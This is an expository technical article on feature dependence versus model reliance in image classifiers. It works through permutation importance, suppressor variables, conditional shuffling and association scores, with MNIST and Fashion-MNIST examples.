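# Do Convolutional Networks Rely on Statistical Dependence in Their Inputs? Tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

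## What dependence and reliance mean for an image classifier

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that sorts images into classes. It learns to do this from a large set of examples labelled by people, and those examples contain many statistical regularities. Suppose that in a set of clothing photographs, one pixel near the top left corner is bright in 40 per cent of the pictures of bags and only 10 per cent of the pictures of trousers. Anyone who knew that pixel's brightness could guess the class somewhat better than chance. A network trained on the photographs might use the pixel in the same way. Another network might recognise bags by their handles and give the same answers whatever the corner looks like. Both networks could be equally accurate, so accuracy alone does not show which one uses the pixel.

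Two variables are statistically dependent when knowing the value of one changes the probabilities of the other. An image classifier involves dependence in two places, so the question "does the network rely on statistical dependence?" can mean two things.

On one reading, the dependence is between pixels and labels. The corner pixel depends on the class, and the question is whether the network's answers rely on such pixels. Hahn (2022), in *Interpretability & Explainability of Black-Box Models*, asked whether the features that matter statistically in a dataset also matter for a convolutional network's accuracy, using the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST.

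The other reading concerns the pixels' dependence on one another. A pen stroke or a sleeve makes groups of adjacent pixels bright together. The question is whether the network's answers would get worse on images in which each pixel kept its usual distribution of brightness values within each class, but the pixels no longer varied together as they do in real images.

A classifier that relies on dependence in one sense need not rely on it in the other. For example, a classifier that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the results can rely heavily on pixels that depend on the label, but its score has no term for two particular pixels being bright at once.

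### The two sets of images

LeCun and colleagues introduced MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in 1998. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built Fashion-MNIST as a replacement in the same format, using product photographs from the online clothing retailer Zalando. Each set holds 70,000 grey images in ten classes, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, which a network receives as 784 brightness values. The Fashion-MNIST classes are T-shirts and tops, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats, sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots, with 7,000 images of each.

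The corner-pixel percentages above are invented, but the way Zalando's researchers prepared the photographs makes that sort of dependence likely. Their program trimmed the blank edges around each product, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels, padded the shorter side with background, centred the product, and inverted the brightness so that the light background became dark. Trousers are tall and narrow, so they fill the height of the image and leave dark columns on both sides, while a squarish bag reaches much closer to the corners. The cropping can therefore make a corner pixel informative about the class even if the pixel shows nothing a person would call a feature of a bag.

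MNIST's digits are easier to classify than Fashion-MNIST's clothing images. Xiao and colleagues cite networks with accuracies above 99.7 per cent on MNIST and offer Fashion-MNIST as a harder test in the same format. Researchers still use the two datasets in this way. For example, *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) tests a quantum learning architecture on both, with the original split.

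### Dependence: what the data contain

Every test involves an image $X$ with pixels $X_1,\dots,X_{784}$, its true label $Y$, and the prediction $\hat Y = f(X)$, where $f$ is the trained network with its weights frozen. The prediction is a function of the image alone, so the true label can affect it only through the pixels.

A pixel $X_j$ is independent of the label if the class probabilities stay the same whatever value the pixel takes. The corner pixel depends on the label. If the only classes are bags and trousers, and they are equally common, a bright corner raises the probability of a bag from 50 to 80 per cent, and a dark corner lowers it to 40 per cent. This makes the corner pixel an informative feature, meaning one that depends on the true label when taken on its own.

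Mutual information puts a number on this dependence:

$$I(X_j;Y)=\sum_{x}\sum_{y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the share of images with pixel value $x$ and label $y$, while $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares with that pixel value and with that label. If pixel and label are independent, $p(x,y)$ equals $p(x)\,p(y)$ everywhere, which makes each logarithm, and therefore the sum, zero. The sum is zero only when they are independent. For the corner pixel it is about 0.09 bits, out of the one bit needed to tell two equally common classes apart. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), a paper on the senses in which a feature can be irrelevant, defines marginal irrelevance as zero mutual information. Hahn uses a broader family, association scores, which average a chosen distance between the label probabilities before and after one learns the pixel's value.

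Correlation is a weaker tool because it measures only the linear part of a relationship. Raskutti and colleagues give the textbook example, in which $X$ follows a bell curve centred on zero and $Y=X^2$. Knowing $X$ fixes $Y$ completely, yet their correlation is zero, since large values of $Y$ go with positive and negative values of $X$ equally often. The same can happen with a pixel. If a pixel is always mid-grey in coats, but in dresses is black half the time and white half the time, its average brightness is the same in both classes. Its correlation with the class is therefore zero, although its value always identifies the class. With ten classes, correlation has the further problem that the labels are not really numbers. Fashion-MNIST codes T-shirts as 0, trousers as 1 and pullovers as 2, and renumbering the classes would change a pixel's correlation with those codes.

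Conditional dependence is the dependence that remains between two variables once one or more others are known. A pixel is conditionally independent of the label given the rest of the image when $I(X_j;Y\mid X_{-j})=0$, where $X_{-j}$ is the other 783 pixels. A pixel can depend on the label when considered alone but be conditionally independent of it given the other pixels, and the reverse is also possible.

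Raskutti and colleagues use the exclusive-or to show that a feature can be independent of the label on its own and still matter once another feature is known. If two independent pixels are each bright half the time, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is bright, then neither pixel alone predicts the label better than a coin toss, but together they determine it. Such features are jointly informative. An exact copy of an informative pixel, by contrast, is redundant, because it depends on the label as strongly as the original but adds nothing once the original is known. A pixel in the middle of a sleeve is probably close to redundant, since it may depend strongly on the label and still add almost no information beyond the other 783 pixels.

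The benchmark results of Xiao and colleagues give a rough hint of how much the relations among pixels matter. Gaussian naive Bayes, which treats pixels as independent within each class, reached 51.1 per cent accuracy on the clothing images and about 52 per cent on the digits. A small neural network with 100 hidden units reached 87.1 per cent and about 97 per cent. Some of this gap must come from another assumption that Gaussian naive Bayes makes, that each pixel's brightness follows a bell curve within a class, which is a bad description of a pixel that is nearly always black.

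### Reliance: what a fixed network responds to

The quantities defined above depend only on the data, so one could compute them without training a network. Reliance is a property of a particular trained network. It measures how much the network's outputs or errors change when one feature changes and everything else stays the same. In the strictest version, which Raskutti and colleagues call the global functional null, a feature is irrelevant to $f$ only if changing that feature alone never changes the output for any input. This condition does not depend on the labels or on how often any image occurs.

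For a measurement one needs realistic alterations and a scale. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, supply both. They take two images $a$ and $b$ at random, put the pixel value from $a$ into $b$, and compare the network's expected loss (a measure of error, such as the share of wrong answers) before and after the switch:

$$e_{\text{orig}}=\mathbb{E}\,L\big(Y,f(X_j,X_{-j})\big),\qquad e_{\text{switch}}=\mathbb{E}\,L\big(Y^{(b)},f(X_j^{(a)},X_{-j}^{(b)})\big)$$

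Their measure, model reliance, is the ratio $e_{\text{switch}}/e_{\text{orig}}$, though they note that the difference $e_{\text{switch}}-e_{\text{orig}}$ would also work. A ratio of 1 means that the switch leaves the loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Switching preserves the pixel's usual range and frequency of values, so the network never receives a brightness that doesn't normally occur at that position, but it removes the pixel's statistical dependence on the label and the rest of the image.

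The practical version is the permutation test of reliance. One runs the network on the 10,000 test images and records the loss. Then one collects the corner pixel's value from every image, deals those values out again at random, runs the same network on the altered images and takes the rise in loss:

$$\Delta_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,f(x_{\pi(i),j},\,x_{i,-j})\big)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)$$

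The symbol $\pi$ stands for the random reshuffling of the images' numbers. Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. Fisher and colleagues average over all possible pairs of images instead of using a single shuffle, which removes the randomness of the shuffle. With 10,000 test images, this takes almost 100 million runs of the network per pixel. They also give a version that needs less computation, which splits the sample in half and swaps values between the halves.

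For digit classifiers, it is safer to measure reliance as a difference in loss than as a ratio. A network whose error rises from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent has a reliance ratio of 2, which Fisher and colleagues describe as heavy reliance, although shuffling adds only 30 errors per 10,000 images. Their error bounds for the ratio also require the original loss to stay above zero, which is unnecessary for the difference.

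A result of zero also needs careful interpretation. If a pixel is black in every test image, shuffling changes nothing, whatever weight the network gives that position. The outputs may also change without changing the average loss, because the shuffle improves some predictions about as much as it worsens others. And changing a single pixel out of 784 may have too little effect to matter. Fisher and colleagues allow the switched feature to be a group of variables, so one can shuffle a whole patch as a unit. This keeps the pixels inside the patch together and breaks only their connection with the label and the rest of the image.

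Very small alterations can mislead even more. Many attribution methods, which score each pixel's part in the output, start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes under a tiny change in one pixel. Raskutti and colleagues applied several of these methods to a small MNIST network and ten images of the digit 0, five that the network classified with most confidence and five with least. On the confidently classified zeros, the gradients were close to zero across the image because the output had already levelled off near its maximum. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave clear scores for the same images. Ten images of one digit are only an illustration, but the mechanism is general. A network can depend on a pixel even when a tiny change in that pixel barely affects the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*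 (2026) makes a related distinction between splitting a prediction into contributions from each feature and finding out how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. The two agree only under assumptions that authors seldom state.

Reliance is a property of a particular network. Fisher and colleagues point out that many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different variables, and they propose reporting the whole range of reliance across good models. They acknowledge that computing this range for neural networks is an open problem. They also distinguish reliance from a common substitute, deleting the feature, training a new model and comparing the two losses. That comparison involves two models, and the new one may learn to predict well without the corner pixel even if the original relied on it.

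Reliance on a feature also does not show that the feature is informative. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, doubt that "using a feature" is a clear notion, since a model may use a variable that is independent of the label (a suppressor variable) only to cancel noise in another. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing importance scores, warns that loss-based scores are not equivalent to measures of statistical dependence.

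### A prediction can follow a pixel that the network ignores

It is tempting to skip the alterations and check whether the network's predictions depend statistically on the pixel. This does not work, and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show why with an example that takes one line. Two inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each 0 or 1, and they are always equal. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it ignores $X_2$ entirely. Someone who watches this model at work and sees that $X_2=1$ can nevertheless predict its output with certainty:

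$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid X_2=1]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[f\mid do(X_2=1)]=\tfrac12$$

The left-hand quantity is the model's average output when we observe $X_2=1$. In those cases $X_1$ is also 1, so the model outputs 1. The right-hand quantity, in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the average output when we intervene and set $X_2$ to 1. $X_1$ still varies as before, so the average stays at one half.

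Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are like $X_1$ and $X_2$, but they match less closely. If the network uses one pixel on the edge of a bag but not the pixel beside it, its predictions will still depend statistically on the unused pixel, because the two usually brighten together. The class can produce the same effect across the whole image. A network that recognises bags by their handles will predict "bag" more often when the corner of the image is bright, because bright corners are more common among bags.

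Raskutti and colleagues prove that conditional dependence and reliance identify the same features if the outcome is an exact function of the features, the function is smooth enough, and each feature can still vary somewhat when the others are fixed. A network's prediction meets the first condition by construction. The last condition is harder to meet for images, because a pixel can often hardly vary once the surrounding pixels are fixed.

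*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* objects to intervention because changing some features while holding others fixed forces the model to process inputs that could never occur.

The 2020 paper gives the example of a model with three inputs, the third of which is always the product of the other two. Changing only the third creates a combination that never occurs in the data, so the model's output for it may not reflect how the model handles real cases. Hahn raises the same concern about shuffling strongly correlated features. In an image, for example, shuffling can put a single bright pixel in the black margin beside a pair of trousers, where no photograph in the dataset has one.

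The shuffle also cannot separate the two readings of the question. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that permuting a feature destroys its dependence on the label and on all other features at once. The loss may rise because the network lost the pixel's information about the class, or because a stray bright pixel disrupted a pattern that the network detects across the whole neighbourhood.

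One remedy is to restrict the shuffle so that a pixel receives only values that fit the rest of its image. In simulations with correlated features, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) found that such restrictions lowered the importance scores and brought them closer to the known true values. But a restricted shuffle measures a different kind of reliance. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, the only value of $X_1$ that fits $X_2$ is the one it already has, so a restricted shuffle would change nothing, and the measured reliance on the only input the model reads would be zero. Testing whether a network reads a pixel at all therefore requires some unnatural images.

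### How a convolutional network combines pixels

The second reading, about the pixels' dependence on one another, is closely related to the design of the network. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives all 784 pixels, each through its own weight, so a layer of 100 units has 78,400 weights. The layer's structure doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. The layer can learn that adjacent pixels depend on each other, but it would learn the same about two pixels at opposite ends of the image just as easily.

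A convolutional layer works through small filters. A filter of 3 by 3 weights $K$ starts in one corner of the image $I$, multiplies the nine pixels beneath it by its nine weights and adds up the products, then moves along by one pixel and repeats the sum:

$$(K*I)_{i,j}=\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1}K_{u,v}\,I_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

A simple nonlinear step turns the resulting grid of sums into a feature map. A filter with positive weights on its left and negative weights on its right responds to vertical edges anywhere in the image. Each filter uses the same nine weights at every position, so a layer with 32 filters needs only 288 weights, plus one constant per filter. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps, so they cover larger areas of the image. Pooling layers keep only the largest or the average value in each small block, which reduces the size of the maps and makes the result less sensitive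 to small shifts. Hahn describes the usual arrangement as convolutional layers at the start of the network and fully connected layers at the end.

Without padding, a 3 by 3 filter moving across the image covers an interior pixel nine times but the corner pixel only once. Training also cannot tune a first-layer weight to the corner alone, because the same weight applies across the whole image. A convolutional network can still come to rely on the corner pixel, because its final fully connected layers distinguish positions, but those layers receive only what the shared filters pass on.

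The architecture does not determine whether a trained network relies on statistical dependence between neighbouring pixels. Training could in principle produce a filter whose only nonzero weight is the central one, and such a filter would treat each pixel separately.

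## Three small examples in which dependence and reliance come apart

A real network has too many possible inputs to check them all, so the three examples below use models with two inputs. These have only a few possible combinations of input values, so one can calculate exactly how much information each input carries and how much error a shuffle causes. In each example, the label is a fair coin toss and the model classifies every original case correctly, so any error after a shuffle comes from the shuffle. The percentages are what the permutation test of reliance would give on a very large test set.

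### Copy, exclusive-or and suppressor

In the copy example, the label $Y$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $X_1=X_2=Y$, and the model outputs $X_1$. Each input alone carries the full bit of information about the label, so the two are redundant. Shuffling $X_2$ has no effect because the model doesn't use it. Shuffling $X_1$ replaces it with a random bit unrelated to the label, which makes the model wrong half the time. The model therefore relies entirely on $X_1$, but no calculation on the data alone could distinguish $X_1$ from $X_2$, because their statistics are identical.

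In the exclusive-or example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent coin tosses, the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and the model computes the same rule. Each input alone carries 0 bits of information about the label, and the two together carry 1 bit. Shuffling $X_2$ leaves its value unchanged in half the cases, so the model still answers those correctly. In the other half, $X_2$ takes the opposite value and flips the model's answer, so the error is 50 per cent.

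An image task has this structure if the class depends on a contrast between patches. For example, two neighbouring patches might differ in brightness on striped shirts and match on plain ones, while each patch is light or dark equally often in both classes. Ranking patches by their individual information about the label would then put these two last, although a classifier that looks only at these patches needs both.

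In the suppressor example, the label $Y$ and a noise variable $N$ are independent, and each is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. The inputs are $X_1=Y+N$ and $X_2=N$, and the model outputs the sign of $X_1-X_2$, which is always $Y$. $N$ is like the lighting in a photograph, which brightens or darkens a pixel on the garment and a pixel in the background by the same amount. Subtracting the background pixel removes this change in brightness. An edge filter in a convolutional network does this kind of subtraction.

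The background pixel $X_2$ carries 0 bits about the label. The garment pixel $X_1$ carries half a bit, because its values 2 and $-2$ reveal the label, while the value 0, which occurs half the time, leaves it a coin toss. A model that saw only $X_1$ could be right at most 75 per cent of the time. Now replace $X_2$ with a shuffled value $N'$:

$$X_1-N'=Y+(N-N')$$

Half the time $N'$ equals $N$ and the answer is still correct. Otherwise $N-N'$ equals $2N$, which is larger in magnitude than $Y$, so the model outputs the sign of $N$. That sign differs from the label half the time, so the overall error is 25 per cent.

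| Example | Input | Information about the label, alone | Information, both inputs together | Error after shuffling this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | $X_1$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| Copy | $X_2$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0% |
| Exclusive-or | $X_1$ | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| Exclusive-or | $X_2$ | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| Suppressor | $X_1$ | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| Suppressor | $X_2$ | 0 bits | 1 bit | 25% |

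The suppressor also reverses the example of Janzing and colleagues, in which predictions were statistically dependent on an input that the model ignored. Here the predictions equal the label, so they are independent of the background pixel $X_2$, but shuffling that pixel changes a quarter of them.

The same thing can also happen with continuous inputs. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out a version in which both inputs contain Gaussian noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only $X_1$ also contains the label. The best linear classifier gives the inputs the weights $\alpha$ and $-\alpha c s_1/s_2$, where $\alpha$ scales the pair of weights to length 1. Shuffling the suppressor raises the squared error by $2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$, which is above zero whenever the noise is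 correlated. With the variances that the paper plots, 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8, the error rises by about 0.51 when the suppressor is shuffled and by about 1.91 when the informative input is shuffled.

Reading the weights directly can also mislead. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that the subtraction $X_1-X_2$ has weights of 1 and $-1$, which suggests that the two inputs contribute equally, even though one of them contains only noise.

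### What "important" should mean

Researchers disagree about whether to call the suppressor important. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, say no. They define a set of features from the data alone,

$$\mathcal F^{+}_{\text{dep}}=\{\,j : X_j \not\perp Y\,\},$$

which contains every feature that depends on the label, and they hold that an explanation should mark nothing outside this set as important. Haufe and colleagues call this requirement the statistical association property. They treat it as necessary but not sufficient, so the unread copy may still be unimportant, but a suppressor can never be important.

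Their case rests on how people use explanations. Wilming and colleagues imagine a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker that would indicate it perfectly if the marker's baseline did not differ between the sexes. A good model subtracts the baseline for the patient's sex, and a clinician who hears that sex was "important" may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about hiring. A model may put weight on a protected attribute, but the weight alone does not show whether the attribute helps to predict performance at work or the model is removing the attribute's influence from some other input.

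They extend the criticism to the tests researchers use to check explanations. Researchers usually remove the features an explanation marks as important and check whether accuracy drops. Removing a suppressor lowers accuracy, so an explanation that highlights suppressors will pass.

These are good reasons not to treat a reliance score as a fact about diseases or job applicants. They don't show that the score is wrong about the model, whose output does change when $X_2$ alone changes. Haufe and colleagues say that intervening on the suppressor in a near-identical example would leave the output unchanged. That is true of a change in the world, since a brighter lamp affects both pixels and the subtraction cancels the effect. The permutation test does alter the output, because it changes only the number that the model receives as $X_2$. Haufe and colleagues also grant that a developer who wants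 to prune unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses.

Such a developer still has a reason to check whether a feature is a suppressor. *Feature salience* (2026), which tests attribution methods with watermarks, notes that suppression often helps a model's performance. Relying on a confounded feature, one associated with the label only because an outside cause affects both, can hurt performance on new data if that association is unstable.

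The exclusive-or is a harder case for the association requirement. Neither input alone is statistically dependent on the label, so both fall outside the set, although together they determine the label completely. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that this makes importance measures computed one feature at a time insufficient. Their example is a label equal to the product of two fair binary inputs. It fails as printed, with inputs of 0 and 1, because learning that $X_1=1$ raises the probability of $Y=1$ from a quarter to a half. With inputs of $-1$ and $1$, each input is independent of the label, and the example is equivalent to the exclusive-or.

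*XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of artificial image tasks for checking attribution methods, includes an exclusive-or task. Every image contains a T and an L, each built from four squares. In one class, both shapes add to the background or both subtract from it. In the other, one shape adds and the other subtracts. *XAI-TRIS* counts the pixels of both shapes as important and calls this equivalent to the definition of Wilming and colleagues. If the two versions of each class are equally common, the equivalence fails for single pixels, because a pixel of the T is bright equally often in both classes. The equivalence requires a broader notion of dependence, between the label and the pixels taken jointly.

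Martin and Haufe want a method that gives credit to the features in the exclusive-or example but not to suppressors. In their main example, a patient's blood glucose is the sum of a baseline, an effect of diabetes, an effect of breakfast and some noise. Breakfast is independent of diabetes, but among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to be diabetic, because the food explains more of the reading. Shapley values divide a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over all subsets of the others. Because of the link between breakfast and diabetes at a given glucose reading, they give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's version sets the other features by intervention in a causal model instead of observing them, and the score for breakfast disappears. The method requires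 a diagram of what causes what, which would be hard to supply for 784 pixels.

*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (König, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) gives the competing notions separate names. A variable has direct importance if the model uses it, and associative importance if it contains information relevant to the prediction, even if the model never uses it. In the paper's example, a model uses zip code and job experience but not ethnicity, which is associated with zip code. Shuffling ethnicity doesn't change the model's predictions, so its direct importance is zero. Its associative importance is above zero because information about ethnicity reaches the prediction through the zip code.

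A variable's associative importance is the amount by which the model's loss falls when inputs drawn at random, unrelated to the case at hand, are all redrawn from their distribution given that variable's true value. In the copy example, the value of $X_2$ also fixes $X_1$, so the error falls from 50 per cent to zero. The unread copy has an associative importance of 50 percentage points and a direct importance of 0. The suppressor has an associative importance of 0 and a direct importance of 25, and for either input of the exclusive-or the values are 0 and 50.

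A regulator looking for discrimination by proxy needs the associative number, because the model in the zip code example would pass if judged by the direct one. Someone testing whether a network relies on a pixel needs the direct number, and König and colleagues' standard example of such a measure is the permutation test.

### Shuffling can create impossible inputs

Hooker and Mentch (2019) object to the permutation test itself in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, which they later expanded with Zhou. If a medical model uses both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The score then includes the model's predictions for pregnant men, although the training data contained no pregnant men.

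Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation between features affects permutation scores, using a label that was a sum of ten features with known coefficients. Five of the features had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. After training on 2,000 examples, random forests and small neural networks gave the correlated pair higher permutation scores than the other three, and often higher than a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct order. In a smaller simulation with two correlated features, only one of which affected the label, they trained 100 neural networks. The networks' outputs varied much more in regions with little data than near the data.

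The size of the problem depends heavily on the model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* gives an extreme case from data on Boston house prices. In a linear regression with interaction terms, shuffling one feature raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices was 84. Restricting the shuffle to plausible values reduced the rise to 0.72. For a neural network on the same data, the ordinary score of one leading feature was about four times its restricted score. The two kinds of score differed much less for a random forest.

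The objection also applies more to some of the three small examples than to others. In the exclusive-or, every combination of inputs occurs in the original data, so shuffling creates no new ones. In the suppressor example, a quarter of the cases after shuffling $X_2$ are impossible, such as $X_1=2$ with $X_2=-1$, but the model happens to classify all of these correctly. Every error comes from cases with $X_1=0$, where both values of $X_2$ occur in the original data. In the copy example, half the cases after shuffling $X_1$ are impossible, and all of the errors come from them.

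The conditional alternative, a restricted shuffle, redraws a feature from its distribution given all the others. The score is still 50 per cent for the exclusive-or and 25 per cent for the suppressor $X_2$. The suppressor's score doesn't change because the redrawn value is always correct when $X_1$ is 2 or $-2$ and is correct half the time when $X_1$ is 0. But in the copy example, the score of $X_1$ falls from 50 per cent to zero, for the same reason as in the example of Janzing and colleagues.

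A conditional score above zero is therefore strong evidence that the model responds to the feature, because the loss can't rise otherwise. König and colleagues prove that a nonzero score also implies that the label depends on the feature given all the others. A score of zero is much less informative, because the model may ignore the feature or the other features may predict its value.

Hooker and Mentch's formulas for a linear model show how much the conditional version gives up. If feature $j$ has coefficient $\beta_j$, the expected rise in squared error is

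$$2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)\ \text{ (ordinary shuffle)},\qquad 2\beta_j^2\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(X_j\mid X_{-j})\big]\ \text{ (conditional)}.$$

For the simulation with ten features, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* calculates the true conditional score of $X_1$, one of the correlated pair. The score is 0.1667 when all the features are independent and 0.0332 when $X_1$ has a correlation of 0.9 with its partner. The function and its coefficients are the same in both cases. The score falls to about a fifth only because the partner already accounts for most of the variation in $X_1$. A pixel in the middle of a sleeve is strongly correlated with many others, so its conditional score may be close to zero even if the network responds strongly to it.

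Conditional redrawing also requires a model of how each feature depends on the others. The method in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* maps each feature to a normal distribution, predicts it from the rest and shuffles only the prediction errors. This guarantees that the altered points follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after the mapping. This assumption looks like a poor approximation for a border pixel that is black in nearly every image.

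Hooker and Mentch also consider deleting a feature and retraining, which tests a new model, and they recommend altering correlated features together. This joint alteration also works without retraining. Shuffling $X_1$ and $X_2$ as a pair in the copy example keeps them equal, so no impossible input appears, and the error is 50 per cent. This shows that the model relies on the pair, but not which of the two features it uses. In an image, the equivalent is shuffling a patch as a unit, which leaves unnatural combinations mainly along the patch's border.

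### Equally accurate models can rely on different features

Each score so far describes a single model. Fisher and colleagues instead consider the Rashomon set, which contains every model in some class whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of a chosen reference model's. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance score in this set. No accurate model in the class relies much on the feature if the highest score is low, and every accurate model relies heavily on it if the lowest score is high.

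In the small examples, one can list every perfect model. Reliance is measured as a difference in error because the original error is zero. The copy data contain only two input pairs, (0,0) and (1,1), and four functions of two bits classify both correctly: "output $X_1$", "output $X_2$", "output 1 if both inputs are 1" and "output 1 if either input is 1". Shuffling $X_2$ gives these models errors of 0, 50, 25 and 25 per cent. All four agree on every pair the source produces, so a larger test set from the same source would not help choose among them.

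For the exclusive-or, the error after a shuffle is always 50 per cent, because all four input pairs occur and there is only one perfect model. For the suppressor $X_2$, the error ranges from 25 to 50 per cent, depending on how a perfect model treats the two impossible input pairs. Every perfect model must therefore use $X_2$, although $X_2$ alone carries 0 bits about the label. A perfect model has to rely on a feature in this way when the label depends on that feature even given all the others. It may or may not rely on a redundant feature, and neighbouring pixels in digits and clothing are probably closer to copies than to exclusive-ors.

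Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending whose formula is not public. They looked at models that reproduce the score well and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not its dominant factors. The conclusion assumes that at least one of those models relies on these features to the same degree as COMPAS.

We don't need such an assumption when we have a trained network, because we can shuffle its inputs directly. The mutual information between each pixel and the label is the same for two networks trained on the same clothing images. If shuffling the corner patch adds 5 percentage points of error to one network and none to the other, no statistic of the images can explain the difference.

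## Comparing what pixels say about labels with what they say about predictions

One can compare a pixel's dependence on the true labels with its dependence on a network's predictions, which, unlike the labels, differ from one network to another. In *Explaining classifiers with measures of statistical association*, Borgonovo, Ghidini, Hahn and colleagues (2023) use this comparison to explain classifiers, and call their approach the Xi-method, after the Greek letter ξ. The method never alters an image, so it doesn't create the impossible inputs that Hooker and Mentch object to. It also avoids masking pixels, which can give different results depending on the colour of the mask.

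### The association score

The method gives each pixel an association score. Start with the shares of the classes in the whole dataset, such as 10 per cent for each of ten garments. Then take only the images in which the pixel has a certain brightness and work out the shares again. The score is the distance between the two sets of shares, averaged over the values that the pixel takes:

$$\xi_j=\mathbb E_{X_j}\big[\zeta(p_Y,\;p_{Y\mid X_j})\big]$$

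Here $p_Y$ is the list of overall shares, $p_{Y\mid X_j}$ is the list for a given brightness, and $\zeta$ is the chosen distance. If $\zeta$ is zero only for identical lists, the score is zero only when the pixel and the label are independent.

Borgonovo and colleagues give three distances and work through a three-class example in which the shares change from $p=(1/3,1/3,1/3)$ to $q=(1/4,1/2,1/4)$. The differences $p-q$ are $1/12$, $-1/6$ and $1/12$.

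| Distance | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | $\sum_l \lvert p_l-q_l\rvert$ | 1/3 |
| Squared 2-norm | $\sum_l (p_l-q_l)^2$ | 1/24 |
| Kuiper | $\max_l(p_l-q_l)-\min_l(p_l-q_l)$ | 1/4 |

The corner pixel from the bags and trousers example has a 1-norm score of 0.3. A quarter of the images have a bright corner, and among them the class shares move from 50:50 to 80:20, a distance of 0.6. In the other three quarters, the shares move to 40:60, a distance of 0.2. The weighted average of these distances is 0.3. The highest possible score for two equally common classes is 1. For ten equally common classes it is 1.8, because a pixel that identified the class would raise one share from 0.1 to 1 and lower the other nine from 0.1 to 0.

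Other distances also fit the definition. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, turns the score into mutual information.

All of these distances compare the shares class by class, so the order of the classes makes no difference. Some well-regarded measures of dependence are affected by the order, including a coefficient that Chatterjee proposed in 2021, which is zero only under independence but requires the classes to be numbered. In *Quantifying and testing dependence to categorical variables*, Hörmann and Strenger-Galvis (2025) construct an example with three classes and a two-valued feature in which one numbering brings the coefficient arbitrarily close to 1 and another numbering of the same data brings it close to 0.

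To estimate the score from a finite dataset, one sorts the pixel's values into $K$ bins and calculates the class shares in each:

$$\hat\xi_j=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\;\zeta\big(\hat p_Y,\;\hat p_{Y\mid k}\big)$$

$N_k$ is the number of images in bin $k$, and $N$ is the number of images altogether.

### Two passes over the clothing images

Borgonovo and colleagues first calculate each pixel's score against the true labels, which requires no model. They then replace the true labels with the trained model's predictions and recalculate the scores. They compare the two lists of scores by their average absolute difference and by their rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the pixels in the same order. When the model is accurate, they conclude from close lists that its predictions recreate the dependence in the data. If the lists are far apart, they conclude that the model predicts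 well without picking up the same statistical relationships.

They tried this on Fashion-MNIST with a pretrained LeNet-type network that was 94 per cent accurate. The network has three convolutional layers, the first two each followed by pooling. They calculated the scores with ten bins per pixel and compared the two passes on the 10,000 test images.

The pixels' scores for labels were very close to their scores for predictions. With the 1-norm, a pixel's two scores differed by 0.024 on average, and the rank correlation was 0.997. The rank correlation was 0.994 with the squared 2-norm and 0.993 with the Kuiper distance. In both sets of scores, the highest belonged to pixels around the garment rather than at the exact centre of the image, perhaps because most garments cover the centre.

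They also scored the pixels separately for each predicted class, by turning the ten-class prediction into ten yes-or-no variables. The highest-scoring pixels for T-shirts were where a long sleeve would be, and those for trousers were in the gap between the legs.

Predictions can vary with a pixel that the network ignores, so a high score on these maps doesn't show that the network uses that pixel. The gap between the legs, for example, would get a high score even if the network recognised trousers only by the waistband. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the high-scoring regions as statistically important for the model, which is easy to misread as a claim that the network uses them.

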